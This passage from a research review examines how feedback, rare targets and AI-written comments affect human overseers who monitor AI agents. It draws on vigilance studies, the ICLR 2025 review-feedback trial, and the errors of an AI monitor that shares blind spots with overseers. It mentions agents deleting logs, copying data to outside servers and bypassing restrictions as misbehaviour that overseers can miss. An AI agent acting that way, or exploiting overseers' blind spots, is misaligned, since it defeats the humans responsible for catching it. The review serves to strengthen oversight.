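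Vigilance researchers call this form of outcome feedback *knowledge of results*. It could help in at least three ways. People might learn what a signal looks like, which would raise their sensitivity. They might learn how often signals occur, which would change their criterion. Or they might stay more alert because someone is responding to what they do. Weidenfeller, Baker and Ware (1962) gave some watchers false knowledge of results, and their detection improved too. False results can't teach anyone to recognise a signal, so some of the benefit must come from alertness or motivation.

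Some of the improvement may also come from a lower criterion. In *Evidence for criterion shifts in visual perceptual learning*, Wenger, Copeland and colleagues report that with practice, people detected fainter visual patterns but also raised more false alarms, with or without feedback on each trial. They traced the extra false alarms to shifts in the criterion.

Alertness probably matters more for an overseer watching a live agent than for one reading transcripts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until they move on. Similarly, an overseer whose attention lapses can reread a line of a transcript, but may never see a live command that scrolled past. Knowledge of results could therefore help in live monitoring even if it teaches the overseer nothing about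 what misbehaviour looks like.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they have plenty of time to look. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed this with expert radiologists in a working hospital. The researchers added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same scans in a session where half the scans showed cancer, they missed 12%.

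The main cause of this *low-prevalence effect* seems to be a stricter criterion, meaning that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they don't expect to find. People who rarely find anything may also stop searching sooner, and they can fall into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. Letting people correct their answers fixes these hasty responses in easy searches but not in difficult ones, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016).

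In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets and searches where about half the trials had one. Rare targets made the criterion stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts in the criterion, so the true average may be lower than 1.80, but the shift is too large and consistent to be due to this pattern alone.

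A stricter criterion is not irrational. If bad cases make up a proportion p of the total, the criterion that minimises the cost of mistakes is

c_best = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. This uses the same assumptions about suspicion as the formula for d′. The table applies it to an overseer with a d′ of 2 who reads 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them bad.

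| Cost of a miss | Best criterion | Bad cases caught, of 20 | Good cases flagged, of 980 | Share of decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 1.95 | 3 | 2 | 98% |
| 49 times a false alarm | 0 | 17 | 156 | 84% |

To be right as often as possible, an overseer would have to miss 17 of the 20 bad transcripts. Few organisations would want this, but feedback that counts every mistake equally would move the overseer's criterion in that direction, even though the feedback would be accurate.

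The evidence suggests that when targets are rare, feedback makes people adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they become less willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found that this shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none. They suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the expectation that nothing will be there next time. Studies with and without feedback may have differed in other ways, but the review also describes direct comparisons. In one, novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells, and rarity made both groups' criterion stricter only when they received feedback. An experiment on spotting road hazards had the same pattern.

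Withholding feedback can cause a different problem. When people classify ambiguous items without feedback and one category becomes rare, they sometimes start putting more items into it. An overseer who seldom sees serious misbehaviour might similarly start flagging harmless oddities. Caruso and colleagues report that this shift occurs in classification tasks but not reliably in search tasks, where withholding feedback mostly prevents people's criterion for reporting a target from becoming stricter.

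Daily summaries may be safer than immediate feedback. Feedback at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect on the shift, although all six results on this came from one publication. But summaries can be unbalanced. In an experiment on reading breast scans described in the review, summaries exaggerated how many targets people had missed, which reversed the usual effect and made people too willing to report cancer. A monitor's daily list of misses could do the same even if it were accurate.

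### Bursts of frequent targets

Feedback can also help people find rare targets if they receive it when targets are common. In 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of getting people to find rare targets more often, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only one of the seven worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

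In the successful method, which Chen and Howe describe, people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for weapons. After practising, they searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a weapon. Ten bursts of 40 images were spread among them. Half the images in the bursts contained a weapon, and people learned whether each of their answers was right. They missed weapons no more often in the images where weapons were rare than in the bursts.

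The bursts kept the criterion from becoming strict, so people also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. The method also adds work, since the bursts added 400 images to every 1,000.

Two later studies used bursts with professionals, one with specialists screening for cervical cancer and the other with airport baggage screeners. In both, the bursts relaxed the criterion and raised d′. Chen and Howe suggest that d′ rose because rarity had lowered sensitivity on those particular materials and the bursts reversed that effect. They also note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials, so an overseer who did one at the start of the morning would probably lose the benefit well before noon.

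Chen and Howe tried to make the benefit last by mixing in extra cases with known targets throughout the work, which raised the share of trials containing targets from 4% to 44%. They told people about the extra cases and gave feedback only on those. They compared this with a system used in Australian breast screening, in which two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. The extra cases replaced the second reader, so the workload was equal. People became more willing to report a target, but the researchers found no convincing evidence of better sensitivity in either of two experiments. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so it could have missed a modest gain.

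Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared the two arrangements directly. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of ordinary trials contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback raised the share of Ts they found in ordinary trials. The timing of the extra trials, in one burst or scattered throughout the work, made no significant difference.

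In the next experiment, which is more worrying for oversight, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied which letter appeared in the extra trials. The more often a letter appeared there, the more its detection improved, and a letter that never appeared there did not benefit. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that was common in the extra trials. If overseers respond in the same way, planted cases of deleted logs will help them find deleted logs but may not help them catch an agent that copies data to an outside server.

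Becker and colleagues also tested whether the feedback itself mattered. Extra trials improved detection even without feedback on them, apparently because seeing more targets made people expect more. The group that received feedback found 75.1% of targets, compared with 68.0% for the group that did not. But this gap did not differ significantly between the block with extra trials and the ordinary block, where neither group received feedback, so part of it may reflect a difference between the groups. The researchers still recommend feedback, partly because it alerts people to targets they missed, which they otherwise can't count when judging how common targets are.

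The researchers interpret the improvement as a likely gain in sensitivity because false alarms did not rise. But false alarms were so rare that a shift in the criterion would have been almost invisible. In the experiment on feedback, extra trials raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4%. If false alarms had started at 1%, a criterion shift large enough to explain this gain would have raised them only to about 1.5%, less than one extra false alarm per person. The eye tracking is better evidence, because people who look in the right places sooner are searching better. However, the task was to find letters on a screen, and an overseer who finds a suspicious command must also decide whether the agent had a good reason to run it.

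Being watched doesn't seem to make up for seeing few targets. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, researchers filmed people in the hope that they would be less willing to risk a miss. According to Becker and colleagues, filming improved detection overall but did not reduce the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Overseers who know that an AI monitor is checking their work might likewise try harder but still miss a disproportionate share of rare cases.

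### Feedback on one's own accuracy when using AI advice

Overseers often see an AI system's verdict when they decide, and feedback on their own accuracy can change how much they trust themselves compared with the system. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied this with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions. Participants first answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right on four of every six questions. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

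About half of the participants then completed a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and, when they were wrong, explained why their answer was wrong and the correct one was right. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six more questions with AI advice.

People who overestimated their own performance had relied too little on the AI system. The tutorial made people much more accurate at estimating their performance, and those who had overestimated themselves then used its advice more appropriately. But the overall improvements in reliance and performance were small and not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves then used the AI system's advice less well and got more questions wrong. He et al. suggest that learning how well they had done may have given them an illusion of being better than the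 AI system.

Another explanation is regression to the mean. Someone who scores better than they expected on six questions has often had some luck, and tends to score lower on the next six with or without a tutorial. He and colleagues judged the tutorial partly by comparing people before and after it, so some of the apparent harm may come from this. The measure of reliance was also coarse, because the AI system was wrong on only two questions in each set. Participants therefore had at most two chances per set to show that they could reject bad advice.

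The result still matters for oversight, because an overseer who learns from an accurate score that they are worse than they thought may start deferring to the AI system. Deferring would have been sensible for many people in this experiment, but an overseer's job is to notice when the system is wrong. An overseer can't tell from a score of 70% whether they and the system make mistakes on the same cases. If they make mistakes on different cases, an overseer who is less accurate than the system can still catch many of its errors.

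In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the confidence an AI system displayed, and that this effect could persist after the system was no longer involved. Telling people immediately whether each decision was right reduced the effect. The experiments on rare targets would not suggest this benefit. Immediate feedback helps here because it gives people a measure of their own accuracy that doesn't depend on how confident the AI system appears.

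A few results cannot provide that measure. The coding overseers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues saw only three results, and their calibration did not improve. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved after a single round of feedback, but that round covered 200 judgments.

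## Experiments in which an AI system gives the feedback

In the laboratory experiments on judgment, the researchers usually knew the right answer to every case, so they could give accurate feedback. But an AI monitor has to work out for itself what is wrong with a person's work. Researchers have tested this kind of feedback on peer reviewers of scientific papers and on debt collectors. A related experiment examined how people work when they know an AI system will mark the result.

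Reviewers of scientific papers are the closest match to overseers, because they are experts who look for flaws in someone else's work and recommend whether to accept it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR received 11,603 papers and assigned about four reviewers to each. An AI system then commented on nearly 19,000 of the reviews.

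### The feedback system at ICLR 2025

Authors often complain that reviews are too vague to act on. The organisers therefore built a system that looked for three kinds of problem in a review:

- a vague or unjustified criticism, such as a remark that the paper lacks novelty with no mention of similar work;
- a question or complaint that the paper already answers;
- an unprofessional remark, such as an attack on the authors' competence.

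For the first kind, the system asked the reviewer for specifics. For the second, it quoted the relevant passage and asked whether that passage answered the question. For the third, it suggested rewording.

The system used five instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024. Two "actors" separately read the paper and the review and drafted comments. An "aggregator" merged the two lists. A "critic" then checked every quotation and factual claim against the paper and deleted comments that were petty or that merely agreed with the reviewer. A "formatter" paired each remaining comment with the part of the review it concerned. Processing a review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents. The models did not see the reviewer's scores for the paper, and the designers did not want them to add criticisms of their own.

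Language models ran four automated tests on the feedback before a reviewer saw it. Feedback failed if it only praised the reviewer, addressed the paper's authors by mistake, repeated what the reviewer had written or had the wrong format. After a failure, the system started again from the beginning, and after a second failure it sent nothing. More than 96% of the feedback passed. Rejecting empty praise fits Kluger and DeNisi's results, but none of the four tests checked whether a comment was true. Only the critic checked that, and it ran on the same model as the actors whose mistakes it had to catch.

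The organisers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups before reviewing began. They selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, a random half in the second and all of them in the third. This produced 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. The system commented on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It found nothing to comment on in another 2,692, and its comments on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

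Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review, and they knew that an AI system had written it. Zou had announced in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* that only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs would see the feedback, and that it would not affect decisions about papers. Reviewers could ignore it or revise their review before the paper's authors saw the review.

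### Effects on the reviews

The table compares reviews with and without feedback. For acceptance, it compares papers with at least one review selected for feedback to papers with none.

| Outcome | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their text | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average number of words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of the authors' reply, in words | 807 | 855 |
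| Average length of the reviewer's answer, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion with authors | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The feedback clearly led reviewers to revise. The 26.6% revision rate slightly overstates the effect because it covers only the reviews that received comments, and the system had left out reviews that were already good. But even if nobody had revised the selected reviews that received no comments, the rate for the whole selected group would have been about 22%, more than twice that of the controls. Still, about a third of the reviewers who revised after feedback would probably have revised without it.

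Reviewers who revised their reviews adopted 12,222 suggestions, about two-thirds of those they received. That was fewer than one in five of the 69,836 suggestions the system sent in total. Thakkar and colleagues used a language model to count the adoptions, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of a test set. Reviewers who received fewer suggestions adopted a larger share of them. This could be a reason to keep feedback short, but the least diligent reviewers may also have written the reviews with the most problems and so received more suggestions.

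Reviewers can adopt a suggestion with a lot of thought or almost none. One reviewer complained that a paper's theorems relied on a strong assumption, and the system asked why this was a problem. The reviewer responded with a full paragraph that cited earlier work without the assumption. In it, the reviewer also asked the authors to describe how their algorithm behaves without the assumption, or to explain what makes their proof hard to extend. Another reviewer noted that a method was tested only on image classification. The system offered two sample questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. Both cases count as adopted suggestions, but in the second the review improved without the reviewer showing any better judgment.

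Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which. The two researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing, so their reviews were excluded. The conference's own summary, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* by Zou and Thakkar (2025), therefore overstates the result when it describes an improvement in 89% of cases.

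The raters may also have favoured the revised reviews because they were longer. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested for this bias in 2022 at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*). They padded ten reviews with useless material, such as copies of the reviewing instructions and the paper's abstract, lengthening them from 200–300 words to 600–850. Evaluators gave the padded reviews an average of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. The ICLR reviewers added far fewer words, and much of what they added was useful detail, so length probably doesn't explain all of the 89%, but the possible bias makes the figure hard to interpret.

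The longer replies from authors are better evidence, because they come from the full randomised comparison and do not depend on anyone's opinion of the reviews. Authors wrote about 6% more to reviewers selected for feedback, perhaps because they had more specific criticisms to answer. However, a longer discussion is not necessarily more useful.

### Scores, decisions and accuracy

Feedback had little effect on reviewers' conclusions. Slightly more reviewers changed a score when they received feedback, but the average change was about the same with and without it. Among reviewers who received comments, those who revised their text tended to lower the paper's soundness score and to become more confident in their assessment. This difference is weak evidence about the feedback's effect, because reviewers chose whether to revise. If feedback did make some of them more confident without making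 them more accurate, their calibration got worse.

The 1.5 percentage point rise in acceptance with feedback was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 3.3, so feedback may have made acceptance a little more likely.

An identical acceptance rate would not show that the decisions were equally good, because feedback could make them much better or worse without changing the rate. Suppose that 310 of 1,000 papers deserve to be accepted and that the conference accepts 310. If 186 of the accepted papers are deserving, the conference's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.17. If feedback raised the number of deserving papers among the 310 accepted to 236, d′ would rise to about 1.95, but the acceptance rate would still be 31%.

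Nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so the trial could not measure d′. Thakkar and colleagues mention that two independent committees at NeurIPS in 2014 assessed some of the same papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. At least one committee must have been wrong in each of those cases. A conference could check whether feedback makes reviewers agree more often, but reviewers can also agree on a wrong decision.

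Clearer reviews might lead to better decisions indirectly. Authors can't disprove a reviewer who writes only that the experiments are unconvincing. If the reviewer names a comparison they think is missing, the authors may be able to point to it in an appendix, and the organisers can see who is right. But a reviewer who has misunderstood a paper can also explain the misunderstanding in more detail, which makes it more persuasive.

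Comments on reviewers' misunderstandings could have improved accuracy directly, but the system rarely made any. To avoid false accusations, its designers allowed it to raise a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. Nearly half of its comments were requests to make concerns about methods more specific. Even when the system did raise a misunderstanding, the comment can achieve little. In one of the few published examples, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the system commented that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

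The equivalent for an overseer would be a monitor that comments on how clearly they explained a flag, but not on whether they were right to raise it. This could still be useful if engineers have to act on the explanation. But it would do little to help an overseer who misses bypassed restrictions, because when they pass a transcript without comment, there is no explanation for the monitor to improve.

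### Reviewers' reactions

In the trial, almost three-quarters of the reviewers who received feedback left their reviews unchanged. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026, *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*) surveyed 51 of the recipients and interviewed nine. In this sample, 57% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so it probably under-represents people who ignored the feedback.

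On average, these reviewers found the comments relevant and were willing to receive such feedback again, but they were neutral about whether it was constructive. Those who didn't revise often called the comments generic or redundant. Some also disliked being criticised after they had finished, and one complained that the system was "like a critic". Several wanted help with harder parts of the job, such as finding earlier work that a paper might repeat. One reviewer who did revise described making "some language changes, but not my decisions", which fits the trial's results on scores.

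More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. This could be a coincidence, because the correlation was modest (−0.30) and Chen and colleagues tested several other characteristics that showed no relationship. If it is real, experienced reviewers may have resisted the feedback, or their reviews may have needed less work. Similarly, a company whose overseers ignore a monitor's comments couldn't tell from the number of ignored comments whether the overseers or the monitor needed to improve.

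The organisers of later conferences have mostly used AI in other ways. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran two AI detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told the area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely AI-written (ICLR, 2026). Area chairs considered this when deciding which reviews to report as low-quality, and the conference removes reviewers who are repeatedly reported. ICLR's account of the process does not mention feedback to reviewers, and ICLR has not reported whether the checks affected how carefully people reviewed.

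Two 2026 projects at other conferences do not replicate the ICLR trial. NeurIPS planned a randomised experiment in which reviewers can consult an AI system while they write, so it tests advice rather than feedback. ICML offered AI comments to authors before they submitted their papers.

### Telling people that the feedback comes from AI

Everyone who received feedback at ICLR knew it came from an AI, so the trial can't show whether people would have responded differently to the same comments from a person. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier field experiment that separated the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of knowing its source. It took place at a large financial company in Asia, where call-centre staff persuaded borrowers to make overdue payments. The 265 participants were new employees on probation,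 who each made 100 calls a day to randomly assigned customers.

Every day for a month, each employee received an email about five of the previous day's calls. It highlighted mistakes in the transcript, such as vague information or an insult to the customer, and suggested what to say instead. Either an AI system or an experienced manager wrote the comments. The company also randomly chose whether to attribute them to the AI system or to a manager, so about half of the employees received false information about the source. The table gives each group's average daily collections in local currency.

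| Who wrote the feedback | Employees believed it came from AI | Employees believed it came from a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who received AI-written feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received feedback from managers. Employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, regardless of who wrote it. The best results came from AI feedback that the company attributed to a manager. When the company is honest about the source, the advantage of AI feedback over manager feedback shrinks to 6.9%.

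The AI system may have done better partly because it wrote more. Its emails identified about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers', and made more suggestions for correcting each one. Tong and colleagues treat this extra detail as higher quality, which is reasonable here because the system was wrong about less than 1% of mistakes in a pilot test. Managers with more time might have closed some of the gap. In the studies that Kluger and DeNisi pooled, feedback delivered by computer also seemed to work somewhat better, but those computers mostly displayed scores or answers.

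In a survey after the experiment, employees who believed that their feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. They also corrected fewer of their mistakes. Among employees whose feedback did come from AI, those who knew this had stopped making about 14 of their first-week mistakes by the fourth week, compared with about 18 for those who thought it came from a manager. This suggests that distrust or fear made people learn less, but the company did not vary either directly, so the explanation is uncertain.

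Believing that the feedback came from AI measurably harmed only employees who had been at the company for less than about four months. Tong and colleagues suggest that longer-serving staff felt more secure, and recommend giving them AI feedback and newcomers human feedback. This seems to conflict with the ICLR survey, in which the most experienced reviewers were the least likely to revise. But nobody in the call-centre experiment had worked there for more than seven months, so even the longest-serving staff were beginners compared with a scientist who has reviewed fifty papers. Job security and confidence in one's own judgment may both grow with experience but have opposite effects on how people take criticism.

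None of the employees had received AI feedback before, and their system used language technology that is now very old. The harm from disclosure may have changed since, and it could be larger or smaller for overseers. They work with AI every day, so AI feedback may seem ordinary to them. But organisations employ overseers because AI systems make mistakes, which gives them good reason to doubt an AI monitor's feedback. In the call centre, less trust meant less learning from feedback that was almost always right, but overseers need enough distrust to notice when a monitor is wrong.

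Presenting a monitor's feedback as a manager's would be a poor way to avoid this problem, since overseers who found out could stop trusting both the monitor and the manager. Tong and colleagues also propose that managers use AI to prepare feedback and then discuss it with employees themselves, which involves no deception if the managers are open about using AI. This would resemble the hospital programmes that involved a respected colleague, which tended to have larger effects.

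### Knowing that an AI system will judge the work

An AI monitor may change how people work before it gives them feedback. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. About half were told that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the rest that a person would. Both groups' captions were to be judged on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were, and a caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Participants received no comments while they worked, so the judge could affect their captions only through what they had been told about it.

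Almog and colleagues then had both ChatGPT and human graders score every caption out of 9.

| Average | ChatGPT as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length, in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Time per caption, in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Captions that included pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Score from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Score from human graders | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones in less time than people who expected a human judge. They also pasted in text about twice as often, which suggests that more of them used outside help, including AI tools. ChatGPT gave higher scores to the captions written for a human judge, but the human graders slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT.

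After adjusting for length, Almog and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation lowers caption quality. Longer captions received higher scores, especially from the human graders, and among captions of the same length, both kinds of grader preferred those written for a human judge. The adjustment is questionable because people wrote longer captions for an AI judge. A long caption was more unusual in the group with a human judge, so its writer may have been unusually diligent, and comparing captions of equal length can mean comparing different kinds of people. An employer who wants good captions would also care about the unadjusted scores, which are mixed.

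The increase in pasting is more worrying for oversight. If overseers believe that only an AI system will read their explanations, more of them might ask another AI system to write the explanation, or even to decide the case. The company would then be paying for a human check that an AI system had done, and a monitor that assessed only the wording might rate the explanation highly. The human graders did give pasted captions higher scores.

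People who expected a human judge also said a high score would make them happier, apart from the money (4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09). Almog and colleagues suggest that this may have motivated them to write better captions. If so, a company could keep some of the benefit by having a person read part of overseers' work. But human grading cost $6,480 in this experiment, while ChatGPT graded the same captions for $11.67.

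### Revised work and later judgments

The ICLR and call-centre trials tested AI feedback under conditions that Kluger and DeNisi's theory and Butler's experiments suggest are favourable. In both trials, the comments were private, addressed a particular passage or call, and suggested what to change. ICLR reviewers could ignore them. At the call centre, the human resources department decided on promotions and dismissals separately from the managers who gave feedback. Neither trial ranked people against each other or gave them an overall score. Neither compared these conditions with alternatives such as public or compulsory comments, so the gains may have come from the content of the comments, whatever the conditions.

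The two trials also measured different outcomes. Call-centre employees applied their feedback to new calls, so their results show that they learned something they could use again, at least while the emails continued. At ICLR, Thakkar and colleagues compared each review with its own revised version. In terms of the distinction between feedback and advice, they tested whether comments improved the review at hand, but not whether reviewers wrote a better first draft the next time.

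Because many reviewers assess several papers, a conference could test whether feedback on one review improves the next. It could randomly assign reviewers, instead of reviews, to receive comments on their first review, then compare how specific their second reviews are before they receive more feedback. This comparison is difficult with ICLR's data because the trial randomized reviews, so the same person could receive comments on one review and not on another. If some reviewers applied what they had learned to a review in the control group, the trial would also have underestimated the effect of the feedback.

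None of these experiments measured whether people became better at telling good cases from bad ones. The call centre experiment measured performance in money, the ICLR experiment counted revisions and words, and the caption experiment had no right answers. They also did not test whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, or whether any improvement lasted after the AI system stopped commenting. Measuring all three in overseers would require having them review planted transcripts with known answers, without the monitor's help, both while the feedback continues and some weeks after it ends.

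## Feedback from a monitor that is sometimes wrong

In a pilot test, the AI system that coached call-centre staff was wrong about less than 1% of the mistakes it reported. New employees make mistakes on almost every call, so such a system has many real ones to find. An AI monitor that checks overseers looks for much rarer mistakes. If few transcripts are bad, even an accurate monitor will usually be wrong when it tells an overseer that they missed one.

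### How often the messages are right

The overseer in the signal-detection example reads 1,000 transcripts, catches 12 of the 20 bad ones and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good ones. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts and 5% of good ones, which gives it a d′ of 2.93, compared with the overseer's 1.90. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the monitor is no more likely than usual to misjudge a transcript that the overseer misjudged. The monitor sends a message whenever the two disagree.

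| Message | About bad transcripts | About good transcripts | Total | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You missed one" | 90% of 8 = 7.2 | 5% of 931 = 46.6 | 53.8 | 13% |
| "You flagged wrongly" | 10% of 12 = 1.2 | 95% of 49 = 46.6 | 47.8 | 97% |

The monitor is wrong about only 5% of good transcripts, but the overseer correctly passed 931 of them, and 5% of 931 (about 47) is far more than 90% of 8 (about 7). Complaints about false alarms are nearly always right because most of what the overseer flagged was harmless.

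The share of "You missed one" messages that are right is

M × h / (M × h + P × f)

where M is the number of bad transcripts the overseer missed, P is the number of good ones they passed, and h and f are the monitor's hit and false-alarm rates. For half of these messages to be right, the monitor would have to flag fewer than about 8 good transcripts in 1,000, instead of 50. The formula also has an awkward consequence for skilled overseers. If this overseer had missed only four bad transcripts, just 7% of the messages would be right, so the people who make the fewest mistakes get the least reliable criticism.

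The monitor's queries are still informative, because 13% of the passed transcripts it queries are bad, compared with fewer than 1% of all the transcripts the overseer passed. A query is therefore a good reason to look again, even though the overseer has probably missed nothing.

The assumption that the monitor's errors are independent of the overseer's is also optimistic. Both may trust the agent's summary of its own work, or fail to open the one file that shows what it did. If these *shared blind spots* mean that the monitor catches only half of the overseer's misses, four "You missed one" messages are right and about 47 are wrong, so the share that are right falls to 8%. The other four misses produce no message, and the overseer may take the silence as confirmation. The monitor's overall record might not reveal the problem, because a monitor that caught all 12 of the bad transcripts the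 overseer caught, plus four of the other eight, would still have a hit rate of 80%.

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters working without help did somewhat worse on sentences that the AI also got wrong, at least among the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. They were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. The overlap between human and AI mistakes could be larger or smaller when the AI is confident.

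### What a trusting overseer would learn

Suppose the overseer believes every message, and most of the monitor's false alarms have a common cause, such as agents deleting their own temporary files, which is harmless. The overseer receives about 47 mistaken messages that fit this pattern and only seven correct ones, each about a different kind of misbehaviour. The pattern is much easier to learn than the seven separate lessons, so the overseer starts flagging deleted temporary files. Because of the other set of messages, they also stop flagging the harmless oddities that used to worry them.

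The table compares this result with that of an overseer who somehow learns to reproduce all of the monitor's verdicts.

| | Before feedback | Learns the monitor's habits on good transcripts | Reproduces every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts caught, of 20 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Good transcripts flagged, of 980 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Share of decisions that are right | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
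| Agreement with the monitor | 89.9% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Bad transcripts that at least one of them catches | 19 | 19 | 18 |

In the middle column, the overseer has replaced 49 false alarms with 49 different ones. Agreement with the monitor rises by more than nine percentage points, but accuracy and d′ do not change. A manager who tracked only agreement would think the feedback had worked very well.

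The overseer in the last column has improved, because the monitor was the better judge, but the overseer and monitor together now miss about one more bad transcript than before.

Mistaken messages can also distort an overseer's idea of how common bad transcripts are. The monitor flags 67 transcripts, so an overseer who treats its verdicts as the truth will think that 67 in 1,000 are bad, more than three times the real number. People who expect more targets need less evidence to report one. If this overseer had known the true rate before and used the formula for the best criterion to adjust to the false one, c would fall from 0.70 to about 0.03. They would then catch 16 of the 20 bad transcripts but flag about 160 good ones instead of 49.

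In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) tested false reports of misses directly. They asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 breast scans, 4% of which contained one. At four points, the researchers told a third of the participants that they were missing around 40% of cancers when most people miss 20%. They had fixed these figures in advance, regardless of how the participants performed. Another third heard that they were doing slightly better than average, and the rest received no feedback.

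People who received the bad news missed fewer cancers than those who received no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their criterion shifted a great deal (effect size almost 2), but the groups did not differ significantly in d′. They took longer to decide that a scan was clear, so they may also have searched more carefully. The false good news had no detectable effect on either kind of error.

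In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues falsely told people that they were missing too many cancers and also raising too many false alarms. False alarms still rose, and this time misses did not fall significantly. With only 20 people in each group, a modest fall could have gone undetected. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a monitor can offset mistaken reports of misses by also reporting false alarms, leaving the criterion unchanged.

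These participants received summaries, whereas a monitor's messages usually concern particular cases. Kunar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schwark and colleagues that used such messages. People searched for a target letter, and on 20% of the trials without one, the computer told them they had missed one. They too missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms, although they also won and lost points for their answers. Caruso and colleagues attribute the change to a mistaken belief about how often targets appeared.

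### Absorbing an AI system's mistakes

Real overseers will not believe every message, especially after they have reopened a few transcripts and found nothing wrong. But people seem to trust a fallible AI system more than they should, and they may not notice how much it has influenced them.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people an AI system's answer only after they had given their own, which is much like getting feedback from a monitor. Fifty participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the AI system called about 65% of all the sets sad because it had learned from slightly biased human judgments and exaggerated their bias.

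Before they worked with the AI system, participants called 49.9% of the sets sad. Over 300 trials with it, they called an average of 56.3% sad, and 61.4% in the last block. These were their first answers, given before they saw the AI system's answer to each set, so they were not copying individual verdicts. They had picked up its general tendency to answer "sad", which in signal detection terms looks like a shift in the criterion.

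Participants changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI system disagreed with them, compared with 11% of the time when another person did. The bias grew more slowly when the researchers presented the same AI system as a person. The call-centre employees, however, learned less from feedback that they believed came from AI, but they could lose their jobs to it, unlike the volunteers judging faces. Overseers could plausibly react either way.

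In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot had people estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and compared three algorithms:

- An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.
- A biased algorithm, which overestimated by about 25 points, pushed their own estimates up by about 2 points.
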